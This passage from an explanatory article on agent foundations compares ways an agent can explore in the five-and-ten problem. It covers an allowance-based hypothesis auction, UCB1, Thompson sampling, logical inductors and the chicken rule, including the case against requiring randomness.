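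Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(i² × n) in round n. Suppose hypothesis 1 is "take the five, get 0.5", hypothesis 2 is "take the ten, get 1", all accounts start empty, and the first tie goes to hypothesis 1.

| Round | Bid for the five | Bid for the ten | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Five |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Five |
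| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | Five |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.458 | Five |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.521 | Ten |
| 6 onwards | 0.5 | 1 | Ten |

In round 5 the second hypothesis pays 0.521 and gets back 1. After that it can always afford its full bid.

The allowance works much like the bonus in UCB1, which also grows without limit while the learner isn't choosing an arm. A hypothesis that has been out of favour for a long time will still eventually accumulate enough allowance for another try. Oesterheld explained in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that the money has to be free because a hypothesis might hold the secret to the universe and still do badly at first.

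These retries never end, but they become rare. The allowances add up to about 24 over the first million rounds, which limits how much the agent can overestimate its rewards in total. Once its estimate is 1, it overestimates its reward by 0.5 each time it takes the five, so it can take the five only about 50 times. An agent that explores with ε = 0.01 takes the five about 10,000 times over the same million rounds.

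But the wait for the first try can be extremely long. If "take the ten, get 1" were fifth in the list and no earlier hypothesis recommended the ten, it would need about 150,000 rounds to collect more than 0.5. In tenth place, it would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. A more generous schedule shortens the wait but, as Oesterheld told Filan, it also leads to more tests of nonsensical hypotheses. The designer has to guess how generous to make the schedule, as with optimistic initial values.

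The agent also needs slightly more computing power than any of its hypotheses. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute which bill the agent was about to take, recommend the other one and predict a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so it could never justify rejecting it.

### The case against requiring randomness

The auction deliberately involves no random choices. Oesterheld and colleagues agree that a computer program can nearly always randomise in a way its surroundings can't predict, but they object to making this part of what it means to be rational. They think a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent faces, and they find it odd for one to rely on situations without usable randomness being rare. This adds to their objection to minimising regret, the goal that randomness usually serves in bandit theory.

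Without randomness, an agent needs another protection against biased tests. Suppose it compares two policies, "take the larger bill" and "take the smaller bill", by their average rewards. It happens to test the first on days when the bills are 1 and 2 dollars, and the second on days when they are 5 and 10. The averages are 2 and 5, so the worse policy looks better. Assigning tests at random would remove this bias, as it does in a medical trial. Judging each policy by whether it delivers the reward it promises also removes it. On a day with a five and a ten, "take the larger bill" promises 10. Its low average from other days doesn't count against it, because it delivered what it promised on those days too.

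The agent still has to act on the hypotheses it tests, including bad ones, because it can only test a recommendation by following it. Oesterheld contrasts this with logical induction, where a new trader can start with so little money that its bets barely move the prices, and still grow rich if its predictions are right. This works because predictions can be checked without anyone acting on them.

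### Confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

The other two bandit remedies have less developed counterparts. UCB1 calculates an arm's bonus from the number of times the learner has pulled it, and its guarantee assumes independent rewards. A market price for "the reward if the agent takes the ten" doesn't include such a count, and may be based on a thousand trials or on one trader's starting wealth. The allowance in the auction is the closest equivalent, but it depends on a hypothesis's place in the list and the round number, not on how uncertain the agent is about an option.

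*Musings on Exploration* compares the two fields directly. It discusses random trials, methods that overrate untaken actions, and methods that add the expected value of information to an action's score. Thompson sampling is the only strategy it identifies that has no separate exploration step, since the agent always does what looks best under the belief it has sampled. A commenter points out that the sampling is still random. The piece favors an agent that explores when it expects the information to make up for the reward lost by exploring, as AIXI does. It argues that the usual setting for logical inductors can't represent this because that setting scores every round separately. These comparisons are opinions, and the piece doesn't prove guarantees for any of the methods under logical uncertainty.

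How well Thompson sampling would work probably depends on what the agent samples. If it sampled a reward for the ten from the misled market's beliefs, it would almost always draw a value near 0, much like a learner with a strongly pessimistic prior. It could instead sample a trader, with probability proportional to wealth, and act on that trader's valuation. The agent would then occasionally act on an honest trader's valuation, just as the dogmatic agent escapes if it sometimes acts on its less likely hypothesis. Neither Garrabrant nor *Musings on Exploration* analyses such a design.

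Oesterheld and colleagues suggest another way to connect the two theories. They conjecture that logical inductors combined with random or pseudorandom choices could be used to build agents that meet the conditions they set out.

### Why most of these remedies need repetition

The chicken rule works even if the agent chooses only once, because it changes what the agent can prove. Random trials and the auction work by producing evidence, which helps only if the agent faces a similar choice later. Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions concern only the long run, so an agent can meet them and still take the five in each of its first million rounds.

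The later choices also have to be similar to the earlier ones. A bandit problem guarantees this, since arm A is the same arm in every round. An agent in a more varied world has to judge which past results apply. In the auction, this depends on which decisions each hypothesis covers. "Take the larger bill" covers any pair of bills, while another hypothesis might make promises only about one rare kind of decision. If that kind comes up only a few times, the agent can reject the hypothesis every time without violating either condition.

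A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* argues that exploration can help with a single choice because an agent can learn from another agent's trials. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one of size 10^999 that faces the same two bills, and learn from what happens when the smaller agent explores. The larger agent would then make its real choice after a long series of simulated ones. This still works only if the smaller agent's situation is similar enough to the larger one's.

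People usually manage without such trials by assuming that the world is regular. A commenter in a discussion of *What would I do*, a post about simple programs that predict themselves, notes that a logical inductor sometimes has to accept real failures to prevent spurious counterfactuals. The commenter adds that logic alone doesn't justify people's assumption, because the universe could be set up to reward one particular person for diving into a sewer, and that person would never find out.
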